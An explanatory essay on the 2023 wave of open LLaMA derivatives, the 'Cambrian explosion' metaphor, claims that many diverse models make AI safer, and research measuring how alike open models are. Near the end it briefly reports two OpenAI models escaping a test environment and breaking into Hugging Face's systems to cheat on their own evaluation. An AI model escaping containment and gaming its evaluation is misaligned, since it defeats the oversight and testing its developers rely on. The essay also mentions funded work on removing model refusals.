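# The "Cambrian explosion" of open AI models after LLaMA: the metaphor and the argument that diversity makes AI safer

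## What happened after LLaMA, and why was it called a Cambrian explosion?

In the spring of 2023 programmers, university groups and small companies began publishing modified versions of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released to researchers in February and whose weights soon leaked. Late that year Meta counted more than 7,000 derivatives of LLaMA and its successor on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, according to VentureBeat's *Forget ChatGPT, why Llama and open source AI win 2023* (2023). Some observers compared the surge to the Cambrian explosion, the geologically sudden appearance of most major animal groups about half a billion years ago. Other people, mostly without using the phrase, argued that many different AI models are safer than a few. The comparison and the safety argument are separate claims, but whether each holds depends on how the new models came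 about.

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. A base model is one trained from scratch on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost. A model family is a base model and everything derived from it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its data and code are public.

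### From a restricted release to a crowd of variants

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It published the code, but researchers had to apply for the weights and accept a ban on commercial use. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) explained that they had trained fairly small models on much more text than was customary, between 1 and 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments), so that the models would be cheap to run. The 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks, though it was less than a tenth of the size.

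Then the weights leaked. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, recounted that someone proposed an edit to LLaMA's code page that contained a link to an unofficial BitTorrent download. A Google memo discussed below dates the leak to 3 March, while *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) puts it less than a week before 14 March. The licence had not changed, but in practice LLaMA was now an open-weight model.

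Hardware was the next obstacle. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, published llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook. It used 4-bit quantisation, which stores each weight in four binary digits instead of the usual sixteen and loses some precision. This shrank the smallest LLaMA to about 4 gigabytes. Willison had it working on his laptop that night and the 13-billion-parameter version the next morning. By 13 March other enthusiasts had run the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, at about ten seconds per token, and on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. In early May the Google memo reported that language models were running on that phone at five tokens per second.

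The LLaMA that Meta released could continue a text but had not been trained for conversation. On 13 March a Stanford group released Alpaca, a LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers that another language model had generated. A collaboration between universities then released Vicuna, fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted on a sharing site. The company Nomic AI collected roughly a million prompts and responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo in a week for GPT4All and kept 437,605 of them.

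| Model | Date (2023) | Starting point | Reported training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February | From scratch | 82,432 GPU-hours (7B) to 1,022,362 (65B) |
| Alpaca | 13 March | LLaMA | Under $600 |
| Vicuna | 30 March | LLaMA | $300 |
| GPT4All | Late March | LLaMA | About $100 for the final run |
| Koala | 3 April | LLaMA | $100 |
| MPT-7B | 5 May | From scratch | $200,000 |

The Alpaca figure comes from its developers' announcement, as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #22*, and the MPT-7B figure comes from Willison (2023), *Friday, 5th May 2023*. The Vicuna and Koala figures come from the Google memo. The memo's dates are a little unreliable. It puts Vicuna on 19 March, but the developers' announcement is dated 30 March, and it puts GPT4All on 25 March, a day before Nomic finished collecting the data.

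The lowest reported costs also somewhat understate what the projects spent. GPT4All's $100 paid for one final run of eight hours, but Anand and colleagues reported spending about $800 on rented processors and $500 on OpenAI's service during development. Even so, altering a base model took far less computing than making one. GPT4All's final run used eight processors for eight hours, or 64 GPU-hours, while the LLaMA model that Nomic started from took 82,432 GPU-hours on the same type of chip, about 1,300 times as many.

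Some of the new models were not built on LLaMA. LLaMA's licence ruled out business use, so Nomic repeated its training on GPT-J, an older open model with a commercial licence. Cerebras and MosaicML trained their own base models. Observers at the time easily lost track of which models came from LLaMA. In *Open-Source LLMs*, Schneier named Alpaca, Cerebras-GPT, Dolly, HuggingChat and StableLM and wrote that most of the new models were based on LLaMA, but at least three of those five were not.

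### How fine-tuning became cheap

Much of a neural network consists of weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers by which the network multiplies its input. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original matrix W₀ and learning only a correction to it, a method they named low-rank adaptation. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that for an input x the layer computes

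W₀x + BAx.

In the smallest LLaMA, a typical matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows (a "rank" of 8), together they hold 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in the original. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model.

Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters for GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the size of the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take up 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes, because they all use the same frozen original. Hobbyists could share a small correction file without sharing Meta's weights. Soon after Alpaca appeared, the programmer Eric Wang published code that used LoRA to repeat Alpaca's training within hours on a single consumer graphics card.

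LoRA probably gets too much credit for the low prices, however. In the GPT-3 experiments, it cut the memory needed for training to about a third and made training 25% faster, which is useful but far short of a thousandfold saving. Vicuna's developers didn't use LoRA. Raschka's *Insights from Large-Scale LLM Training Runs* notes that they updated all 13 billion parameters. Their reported bill was still only $300. The runs were short mainly because the datasets were small, with tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, whereas LLaMA had needed a trillion tokens. LoRA let people with one graphics card do the work, and it made the results small enough to share.

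### Karpathy's phrase and its rivals

On 6 May 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, wrote on Twitter that the ecosystem of open-source language models was "experiencing early signs of a cambrian explosion". Mushen and Shannon's newsletter article *AI's Cambrian Explosion* reproduced the post, and Abdullin's *What to do in a Cambrian explosion?*, published in another newsletter that week, credited him with the phrase. Both headlines left out "early signs".

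Karpathy began his explanation by saying that training a base model was still very expensive ("supercomputer + months"). Together with the costs above, this suggests that the explosion consisted of cheap modifications to a small number of expensive base models.

Other labels were already in use. On 30 January, before LLaMA was released, Hazy Research's *AI's Linux Moment* (2023) had compared open AI models to Linux, the free operating system that volunteers and companies maintain together. Willison wrote on 11 March that language models were having their "Stable Diffusion moment", and Replicate's *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023) drew the same parallel a week later. Stable Diffusion is an image generator whose open release in August 2022 let people run it on their own machines and modify its internals, and many new tools quickly followed.

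The most influential rival appeared two days before Karpathy's post, when Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked memo by a Google researcher in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They said they had verified its authenticity but disagreed with it. A "moat", in business slang, is an advantage that keeps competitors out. The researcher argued that Google had none because each LoRA correction costs about $100 and people can stack one on another, adding dialogue to instruction-following and then reasoning to both. The researcher thought that many people improving small models this way would overtake a company that retrained a giant model from scratch and threw away the accumulated improvements each time. The researcher saw Meta as the one clear winner, since outsiders were developing its architecture for free.

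The memo's author called the best open models "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", based partly on a test in which GPT-4 graded answers on a scale where ChatGPT scored 100%. According to *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023), LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version scored 68%, Alpaca 76%, Vicuna 92% and Google's own chatbot, Bard, 93%. The author admitted that this method was suspect. Another basis was a trial in which human judges preferred Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time.

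Fine-tuning had plainly improved how LLaMA answered people, but it barely raised the model's scores on seven benchmarks of common sense and question answering. Anand and colleagues measured an average of 63.0 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and 63.1 for the Vicuna model made from it, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

Willison was writing about who can run and alter a model, and the Google researcher about who can make money from one. Unlike their labels, the Cambrian comparison depends on the models being different from one another.

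The phrase was also well worn. *The Economist* ran a special report on technology start-ups in January 2014 under the title *A Cambrian Moment*. The following year Gill Pratt, a roboticist who had run a robotics competition for the US defence research agency DARPA, published *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* Pratt took the biology more seriously than most. One hypothesis is that the evolution of eyes set off the Cambrian explosion by making animals much better at hunting and finding mates. Pratt proposed that deep learning and "cloud robotics", in which each robot draws on what all the others have learned, might together set off a similar explosion in robotics.

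### The event in the fossil record

The Cambrian period began about 539 million years ago. Most of the major animal groups appear in the fossil record within roughly 13 to 25 million years of that date, depending on where palaeontologists draw the end of the episode. They include arthropods (animals with jointed legs and hard outer skeletons), molluscs, and early relatives of the vertebrates. Biologists speak of new body plans, the basic layouts that all later members of a group inherit. Much of the evidence comes from two fossil beds that preserve soft tissue, Chengjiang in China (about 518 million years old) and the Burgess Shale in Canada (about 508 million).

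These animals had much older ancestors. Large soft-bodied organisms appear in the fossil record from about 575 million years ago, and trails and simple burrows show that animals were moving over and through the sea floor before the Cambrian began. *Kimberella*, from about 555 million years ago, may be a relative of the molluscs. In *The Cambrian Conundrum* (2011), Douglas Erwin and colleagues used genetic comparisons to estimate that the last common ancestor of living animals existed around 800 million years ago. If so, many lineages separated long before they left recognisable fossils. Researchers still disagree about what set off the Cambrian explosion. Some favour rising oxygen, and others favour new ways of controlling genes, predation or vision.

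The Cambrian explosion is remarkable less for its number of species than for their disparity, which is how much their forms differ from one another. Entomologists have described some 400,000 species of beetle, all variations on the same body plan, whereas the Cambrian had few species with widely different forms. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that the Burgess Shale animals were more disparate than everything in today's oceans. Derek Briggs, Richard Fortey and Matthew Wills measured arthropods in 1992 and found that Cambrian disparity was about equal to that of living ones, which is still striking because more than a million arthropod species have now been described. Like the beetle count, Meta's figure of 7,000 derivatives doesn't show how much LLaMA's descendants differed from one another.

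People who apply the phrase to AI borrow the ideas of speed, variety and a trigger from the biology. The speed is beyond dispute, and the trigger is much easier to identify than in the Cambrian, since a capable base model became available to people who could afford to modify it. The Cambrian explosion also had earlier roots, which users of the metaphor seldom mention, and so did the growth of open models. LoRA dates from 2021, and Hugging Face's *2023, year of open LLMs* (2023) lists several large open models from 2022, including BLOOM and Meta's own OPT.

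The parts they leave out are mostly unpleasant. Cambrian animals ate each other, and many palaeontologists think that predators drove the spread of shells, spines and burrowing. Many lines also died out. The five-eyed *Opabinia* has no living descendants, and an extinction about 513 million years ago destroyed most of the reefs built by sponges called archaeocyaths. An outdated fine-tuned model, by contrast, can stay on a server indefinitely. Abdullin did forecast a market shake-out, in which large companies would turn the best techniques into cheap standard products. But failed Cambrian animals had millions of years to disappear, while Karpathy's post came ten weeks after LLaMA's launch.

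## Who argued that many different models are safer than a few?

In 2023 the argument came mainly from three camps: Hugging Face, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement. E/acc began online in 2022, favours the fastest possible technological growth and opposes most AI regulation. The three camps talked about ecosystems, competition, variance and counterweights. None of the passages below uses the phrase "Cambrian explosion", and no use of it by anyone in these camps has turned up, though a passing one may exist. The speakers also meant different things by diversity. Some wanted a variety of models, but more wanted a variety of companies, or of people with access to the same models.

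### Hugging Face

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, testified to the science committee of the US House of Representatives on 22 June 2023. According to the published record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he told members that people had shared over 200,000 open models on the site, 5,000 of them in the previous week. He cited these numbers as a sign of how much small companies were building with AI. On safety, he focused on power, saying that openness would give charities, universities and policymakers the means to "counterbalance the power of big private companies". He said it would also make companies more accountable and prevent "black box systems", whose workings outsiders can't inspect.

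One of his examples of safer AI was BLOOM, which Stanford researchers had rated the model most compliant with the EU's draft AI Act. They mostly scored how much developers disclosed, so the rating supports his point about accountability but has no bearing on whether having many models is safer.

Hugging Face was more guarded in its *Written evidence (LLM0019)*, which it sent to a House of Lords inquiry that September. It wrote that outsiders with access to a model can audit it and develop safeguards, and that a fully closed model may lack outside expertise. It also conceded that a fully open model "risks misuse". The company listed "concentration of authority" among the risks to society, but it didn't argue that a greater variety of models would reduce any of them.

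Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, came closer to a claim about variety. In Interconnects' *Different development paths of LLMs*, he wrote that working there had taught him that an open-source community thrives on having many options, which "removes any single point of failure". But he was writing about research. As he understood it, each team at OpenAI and Google handles one part of a model, while in the open many small teams retry every idea, which reveals which methods work reliably and which worked only by luck. That is a good argument for replication, but it doesn't show that a hospital or a bank is safer when others run different models. Lambert also thought that new base models might be rare and that each would "reset" the tree of models built on it. If so, many of the options would share a starting point.

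Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it gains when people make more of them. Shahin Farshchi, whose firm Lux Capital had led Hugging Face's latest funding round, testified beside Delangue and warned that control of computing power could become as concentrated as control of oil was under Standard Oil. The committee's chairman mentioned the investment when he introduced them. These interests are a reason to check claims such as whether Google, Microsoft and Amazon dominate the supply of computing power, but they don't show that the claims are false.

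### Andreessen Horowitz

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. He wrote that open-source AI should be allowed to spread freely and compete with large companies and start-ups, without regulatory barriers. He thought large companies should be free to build AI as fast as they liked, but shouldn't get a government-protected cartel. He recommended using AI to defend against criminals and hostile states.

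Andreessen's argument is for competition and only loosely about safety. He called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a category error, so he had little reason to ask whether having many different models would make that less likely. The danger he took seriously was that a few companies, or China, would end up in control.

The firm backed this position by announcing grants for open-source developers on 30 August 2023, with no shares in return. In *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) called "a thriving open source ecosystem" essential if AI was to save the world. They wrote that hundreds of small teams and individuals were improving open models and helping people understand the technology more fully. Their examples included research on security flaws, but also "removing censorship from LLM outputs", which usually means training a model to stop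 refusing requests. Both kinds of project add to the variety of models, but only the security research is plausibly a safety measure.

In December 2023 a16z led a large investment in Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and Andreessen sat on the board of Meta. But a16z also owned shares in OpenAI, so restrictions on open models would not have hurt every company it had backed.

### Effective accelerationism

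Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who co-founded e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, made the most ambitious version of this argument in a December 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Lex Fridman Podcast). The interview came a few weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and nearly broke up the company.

Verdon said he wanted "fault tolerant progress" and took the idea from quantum computing, his former field. Quantum bits are fragile, so engineers spread each piece of information over many of them so that a fault in one place can't destroy it. He thought control over AI should be spread out the same way. People, he said, "can get corrupted, they can get bought out", and if a few of them run everything, corrupting those few corrupts the whole system.

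In Verdon's analogy, the faults are failures of the people in charge, and the design protects technological progress. A world of many independent laboratories could be fault tolerant in this sense and still keep going when it ought to stop. Verdon also didn't mention that error correction works best when faults are local and mostly independent. In 2021 Matt McEwen and colleagues at Google reported that a single cosmic ray can disturb many quantum bits on a chip at once, which is a serious problem for this reason.

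Verdon often spoke of "variance" in ideas, companies, products, cultures, governments and currencies. He argued that it keeps a system adaptive, because resources can move to whichever arrangement "leads to its growth". To connect growth with safety, he relied on the market. He said that anyone who deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so customers will avoid unreliable products and "the market will positively select for AIs that are more reliable, more safe". He expected independent auditors to appear without a legal requirement, since buyers would want proof. Fridman objected that markets have imperfect information, manipulation and people acting in bad faith. Verdon answered that this was why people needed freedom of speech and information.

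Verdon also wanted "a near equilibrium of capabilities", in which open models trail the leading companies closely enough that none of them can dominate the market. He doubted that there would be a "fast takeoff", in which one system improves so quickly that nobody can catch up, but if he was wrong, even a small lag could be decisive.

Verdon also had a company to promote. His start-up, Extropic, was developing a different kind of AI hardware, and he said someone could capture the whole industry through the chip designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC or the equipment maker ASML.

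### Versions from outside the three camps

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. Howard (2023) argued that such rules would give a few companies the full models and everyone else a restricted service. In his view, outsiders would then try to buy, steal or copy the weights, and the gap in power could end in violence. He added that less competition would mean less safety, because there would be "a single point of failure" and a stronger profit motive for taking risks.

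Howard relied on "the massive diversity and expertise of human society at large" to protect against misuse. He meant a diversity of defenders, who could all be using the same model. His argument assumes that most people have good intentions, which is probably true, and that they can stop the few who don't, which is much less certain because an attacker may need to succeed only once. Howard acknowledged that open source was no "silver bullet".

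Karpathy, who had made the Cambrian comparison popular in 2023, used a different biological image when he spoke to start-up founders in March 2024. In the transcript, *Making AI accessible with Andrej Karpathy and Stephanie Zhan*, he hopes for an economy "like a coral reef" of start-ups. He was uneasy about "five megacorps taking over", since advanced AI would magnify their power. The reef stood for a variety of companies, many of which might build on the same few models. Karpathy used the Cambrian phrase and had a mild version of the worry about power, but he apparently never joined the two into one argument.

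Academic researchers made the claim most clearly about models. Howard quoted a joint submission to the US government in which Stanford and Princeton groups warned that limiting who may build foundation models (FMs, large general-purpose models on which others build applications) would "reduce the diversity of capable FMs" and might create single points of failure in complex systems. He also cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who listed monoculture first among the dangers of licensing. In a monoculture, many users depend on the same or nearly the same system and so share its faults.

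Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this point most carefully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They compared foundation models with computer processors. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that exposed a large share of the world's computers because so many relied on chips from Intel and ARM. If thousands of applications run on one foundation model, a flaw in it could likewise reach all of them. People can customise open models more deeply than closed ones, so applications built on open models may behave less alike, and shared failures may be less severe.

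The authors presented this as one possible benefit, to be weighed against the risk that open release adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology. They also doubted that open models would do much to reduce concentration in computing hardware. The argument is weakest where it relies on customisation, because a thousand applications built on variants of one open base model might behave differently in daily use and still share most of its faults.

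### Four claims under one heading

The speakers combined four arguments: redundancy, balance of power, market selection and scrutiny. Each depends on its own premises, so evidence for one may not support the others.

Redundancy means that when one model fails, others keep working. It helps only if the models fail on different cases and users can compare them or switch. Suppose three models each make mistakes on 10% of cases. If the mistakes are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1% of cases, but if the models are copies, all three are wrong on 10%. One working model must also be enough to prevent the harm. That assumption is reasonable when several models check a medical diagnosis, but false when one bad model is enough to cause the harm. If ten models each have an independent 1% chance of enabling a disaster, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

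Delangue, Verdon and Howard relied most on the balance-of-power argument, which addresses the danger that one company or government controls the strongest AI and abuses it or loses control of it. Spreading AI helps if rivals are nearly equal, if defence can keep up with attack, and if the rivals restrain one another more than they drive one another into a race. Power can be spread without the models being different. If a hundred organisations each ran the same open-weight model on their own machines, power would be widely spread, but every copy would have the same faults.

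Market selection works only if buyers notice which products are unsafe and the people who cause harm have to pay for it. Those conditions are plausible for a customer-service chatbot that makes up refund policies. They are much less plausible when the victims aren't customers, or when failures are too rare and too large for anyone to learn from the first one. Liability, which Verdon favoured, would help with harm to outsiders, but it is hard to enforce against an anonymous person who has downloaded a model. The market also selects for whatever buyers want, which may be a model that refuses less. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks fears that competition will favour AI systems over people.

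For scrutiny by many people to work, outsiders need access, skill and time, and their corrections must reach users. A developer can publish a repaired version of an open-weight model but can't recall the old copies. Outside scrutiny also doesn't require many models, or even open ones. At the hearing where Delangue spoke, Rumman Chowdhury, then a fellow at Harvard, proposed giving independent researchers access to companies' models and legal protection for testing them. Having many models may make scrutiny harder, because it divides reviewers' attention. Hugging Face (2026) reported in spring 2026 that its site had more than 2 million public models.

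Of the safety claims, redundancy depends most on how different the models are, and the three camps made it least often. It links the safety argument to the Cambrian comparison because both require disparity, meaning large differences among the models.

### How the same people argued in 2025 and 2026

Nationality became much more prominent in these arguments. In May 2025 Andreessen still thought that an open model might become the world's standard, much as Linux did on servers. But he now held that a model's origin matters as much as its openness, according to a summary in TBPN Digest's *Marc Andreessen at a16z LP Day* (2025). He reasoned that training puts values into the weights, so it matters whether courts, schools and hospitals run on American or Chinese models. This partly conflicts with a general case for diversity, since models with foreign values would add variety. In July 2026 more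 than 200 companies and organisations, including NVIDIA, signed an open letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

The worry about power persisted. Verdon discussed a "Second Amendment for AI", a reference to the American right to bear arms, in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025) announced a16z's third set of grants in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* and described the aim as supporting work "outside of the major labs". The recipients included people who test AI models and people who look for ways around their restrictions, so the programme had moved a little towards scrutinising models. In July 2026, a16z's podcast presented both camps' arguments within a week. Delangue argued for competition over consolidation in *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). Horowitz, a16z's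 other founder, then defended open models on grounds of security, innovation and competition in *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026).

That month Delangue also gained a better example for his argument than any he had in 2023. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) recounted that two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on their own evaluation. Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack with commercial American models, but they refused because the records contained working attack code. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 events. "We defended ourselves with an open model", Delangue told CBS.

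This is evidence for a kind of redundancy, because several models failed on the same task for the same reason and one from elsewhere did not. But Delangue attributed the failures to the commercial services' guardrails. Hugging Face needed a capable model it could run without guardrails, and a single open-weight model, which attackers can also run, would have been enough.

Delangue was making a different argument about China at the time. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, which he credited to Chinese labs building openly on each other's work while American labs are "building in silos". Stan called this framing convenient for a company that hosts open models. Delangue was also arguing for sharing, which could easily make models more alike.

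Hugging Face's own independence then came into question. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the site open to developers who use other firms' hardware (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). The deal would give the chip company that Verdon had named as a point of failure ownership of the main site for sharing open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who strongly supported open models, resigned in November. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that Delangue repeated his commitment to open source while the purchase was still pending.

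In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) observed that Nvidia has its own reason to support open models, because if a few large customers come to dominate AI, they can design their own chips and cut into its profits. Lambert still defended open models, but no longer on the grounds that many options lead to robust results. He warned that restricting open models would concentrate power, reduce safety research and hold back innovation for years. He also called a major hack using a popular Chinese open-weight model "a matter of when, not if".

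## How different are the open models from one another?

Many of the 2 million models on Hugging Face are versions of other models on the site. Each copy that someone has quantised to fit on a laptop has a separate entry, as does each LoRA correction file. Most of these entries get little use. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of 1.88 million models but 97.6% of the downloads. Only 2,875 models were ever among a week's 200 most downloaded, and these made up 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face later gave the same percentage for the top 200 models overall, probably by misreading this figure.

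Researchers have studied how varied the models are by tracing which ones descend from which and comparing how they respond to the same input.

### Family trees

People who upload a fine-tuned model can tag it with the name of the model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg's *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses these tags to build family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Thirteen of Granite's 18 direct descendants are only quantised copies, and just two of the 18 have descendants of their own. A few lineages in other trees run to nearly 40 generations.

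As a stand-in for DNA, the authors used the text of each model's entry on the site, which lists its licence, languages, task and other tags. They converted each entry into a list of numbers, v, with one number for each term. The number is higher if the term appears often in that entry and rarely in others. The similarity of models i and j is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖)

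This is 1 if two entries use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they have no terms in common. For a single trait, such as language, the authors also calculated a mutation rate between a parent's set of values, P, and a child's, C:

mutation rate = 1 − |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|

Suppose the parent lists English, French and German, and the child lists French, German and Spanish. They share two of the four languages, so the mutation rate is 0.5.

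Relatives turned out to be more alike than random pairs, as one would expect. More surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If mutations were random, each sibling would drift off in its own direction and the opposite would be true. Instead, the children had mostly changed in the same ways:

- Licences changed in 15% of parent–child pairs, usually from a company's restrictive terms to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's licence.
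- Lists of supported languages became shorter and drifted towards English alone.
- Documentation shrank to about half the length of the parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had pages with wording that marked them as automatically generated.

These results describe the labels on the models. A model whose entry lists only English may still answer in French, and siblings may have similar entries because their makers used the same upload software. The trees also exaggerate the number of separate families. For example, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 count as unrelated because neither was made from the other, although Alibaba developed both. Still, the results suggest that people who start from the same model tend to modify it, or at least describe it, in similar ways.

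A few models also account for a very large share of the descendants. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their traits become common there because they were the ones who arrived. For example, a rare form of dwarfism is unusually common among the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, and geneticists have traced it to one couple who immigrated in 1744.

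Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, looked for this pattern in Laufer and colleagues' data. He studied only vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Of 22,928 models fine-tuned from text generators, 50 (0.2%) were labeled as handling images. Of the 1,063 fine-tuned models with that label, 94.5% came from a parent that already had it. Three parents accounted for 48.9% of the fine-tuning links between vision-language models, and one, from the South Korean company Naver, accounted for 28%.

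Vision is about as close as a language model comes to a new body plan, and it hardly ever came from the kind of cheap fine-tuning that produced the surge of 2023. About 60% of the vision-language models had no recorded parent model. Some of them probably do have a parent, because developers often build a vision-language model around an existing text model, so vision-language models and text models are less separate than the records suggest.

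### One favourite base model after another

Across the whole site, downloads became much less concentrated before they began to concentrate again. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. The share of developers outside the top twenty rose from 20% to more than half. The researchers credited each download of a derivative to the maker of its base model, if they could identify the base model. They evidently missed some, because a later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* still lists the community account of LM Studio, which repackages other people's models, among the leading developers. Downloads are therefore probably spread less widely among makers of base models than these figures suggest.

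Downloads started to become more concentrated in 2025. Among models less than a year old, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, including 14% for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and American developers had 15.8%. Most of the other downloads were of models released by individuals and online groups with no clear nationality, many of whom adapt or repackage models from the big companies.

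These totals include image generators, speech recognisers and small programs that sort or index text. So does a figure that Delangue gave in 2025, just after Meta announced a billion downloads of Llama. He replied that Llama made up only 3% of Hugging Face's downloads that March, according to *A diverse and decentralized ecosystem of AI models*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum. He took this as evidence against the idea that one model would "rule them all".

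The pattern is very different among language models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and new derivatives of them, excluding most repackaged copies. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024, and by February 2026 Qwen's share was 69%.

| | Meta's Llama | Alibaba's Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new derivatives, winter 2023–24 | 25% (November) | 1% (January) |
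| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 11% | 69% |
| Cumulative downloads to March 2026 | 476 million | 942 million |
| Total derivatives, mid-2025 | 27,000 | 113,000 |
| Total derivatives, August 2026 | About 32,000 | 151,448 |

The first three rows come from Lambert and Brand. The mid-2025 totals come from Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, and the August 2026 totals come from a later Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quoted. That later report also lists 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Qwen therefore has a large rival, though people were still adding about 200 Qwen derivatives a day.

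Developers briefly favoured Mistral between Llama's early lead and its 2024 peak. European models, mostly Mistral's, were the base for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 4% two years later. The most popular base model has changed several times since LLaMA, but one or two companies' models have usually accounted for a large share of new derivatives.

Download figures are hard to compare. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months, while Hugging Face's figures for 2026 were 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Lambert and Brand recorded 154 million Qwen downloads in February, which at that rate would be less than a billion in six months, so Alibaba may be counting other sites or more kinds of model. Automated software also downloads small models repeatedly. On OpenRouter, a service that runs models for developers, DeepSeek's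 models processed 31% of the open models' tokens in January 2026 and Xiaomi's processed 27%. People were therefore using a somewhat wider range of models than they were modifying, although the leading developers were again Chinese.

### Similar answers and similar mistakes

Models from different families might still behave alike, and relatives might behave differently. To find out, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, gave 305 models the same 600 prompts from six standard benchmarks. They converted each answer into numbers with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. They then joined the numbers for each model's 600 answers into one long list, E, and multiplied it by a random matrix, A, to get a much shorter list:

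τ = AE

Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so models that give similar answers end up close together. Fine-tuned models were close to their base models. Vicuna, for example, appeared among the original Llama models. Using these lists, a classifier could distinguish 83 documented pairs of related models from 83 random pairs with at least 92% accuracy, although each test used only about a fifth of the pairs.

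Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on mathematics problems. Training on ten examples moved the model a distance of 0.69 from its starting point, and training on 10,000 moved it only slightly further, to 0.80. The early jump may largely reflect a change in how the model formatted its answers. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning alters local traits and leaves most inherited behaviour intact.

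They then drew an evolutionary tree of the model families. Its branches roughly follow the order in which developers released the models, but the algorithm will produce a tree from any set of distances, whether or not the things it compares have a common ancestor. The link between Llama and Qwen in the tree therefore shows that they are similar, but not that they are related by descent.

Models with no common ancestor often resemble each other because developers can train one on another's output. Alpaca, Vicuna and GPT4All, for example, combined Meta's weights with text from OpenAI's models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested this approach by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT output. Human raters judged about 70% of the answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models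 improved little or not at all on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving unless the training data closely matched the task. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but much less of its ability. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

That result is now dated. In January 2025 DeepSeek made small Qwen and Llama models much better at mathematics by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its reasoning model R1. With enough good data, imitation can transfer ability as well as style, which gives different model families one more way to become alike.

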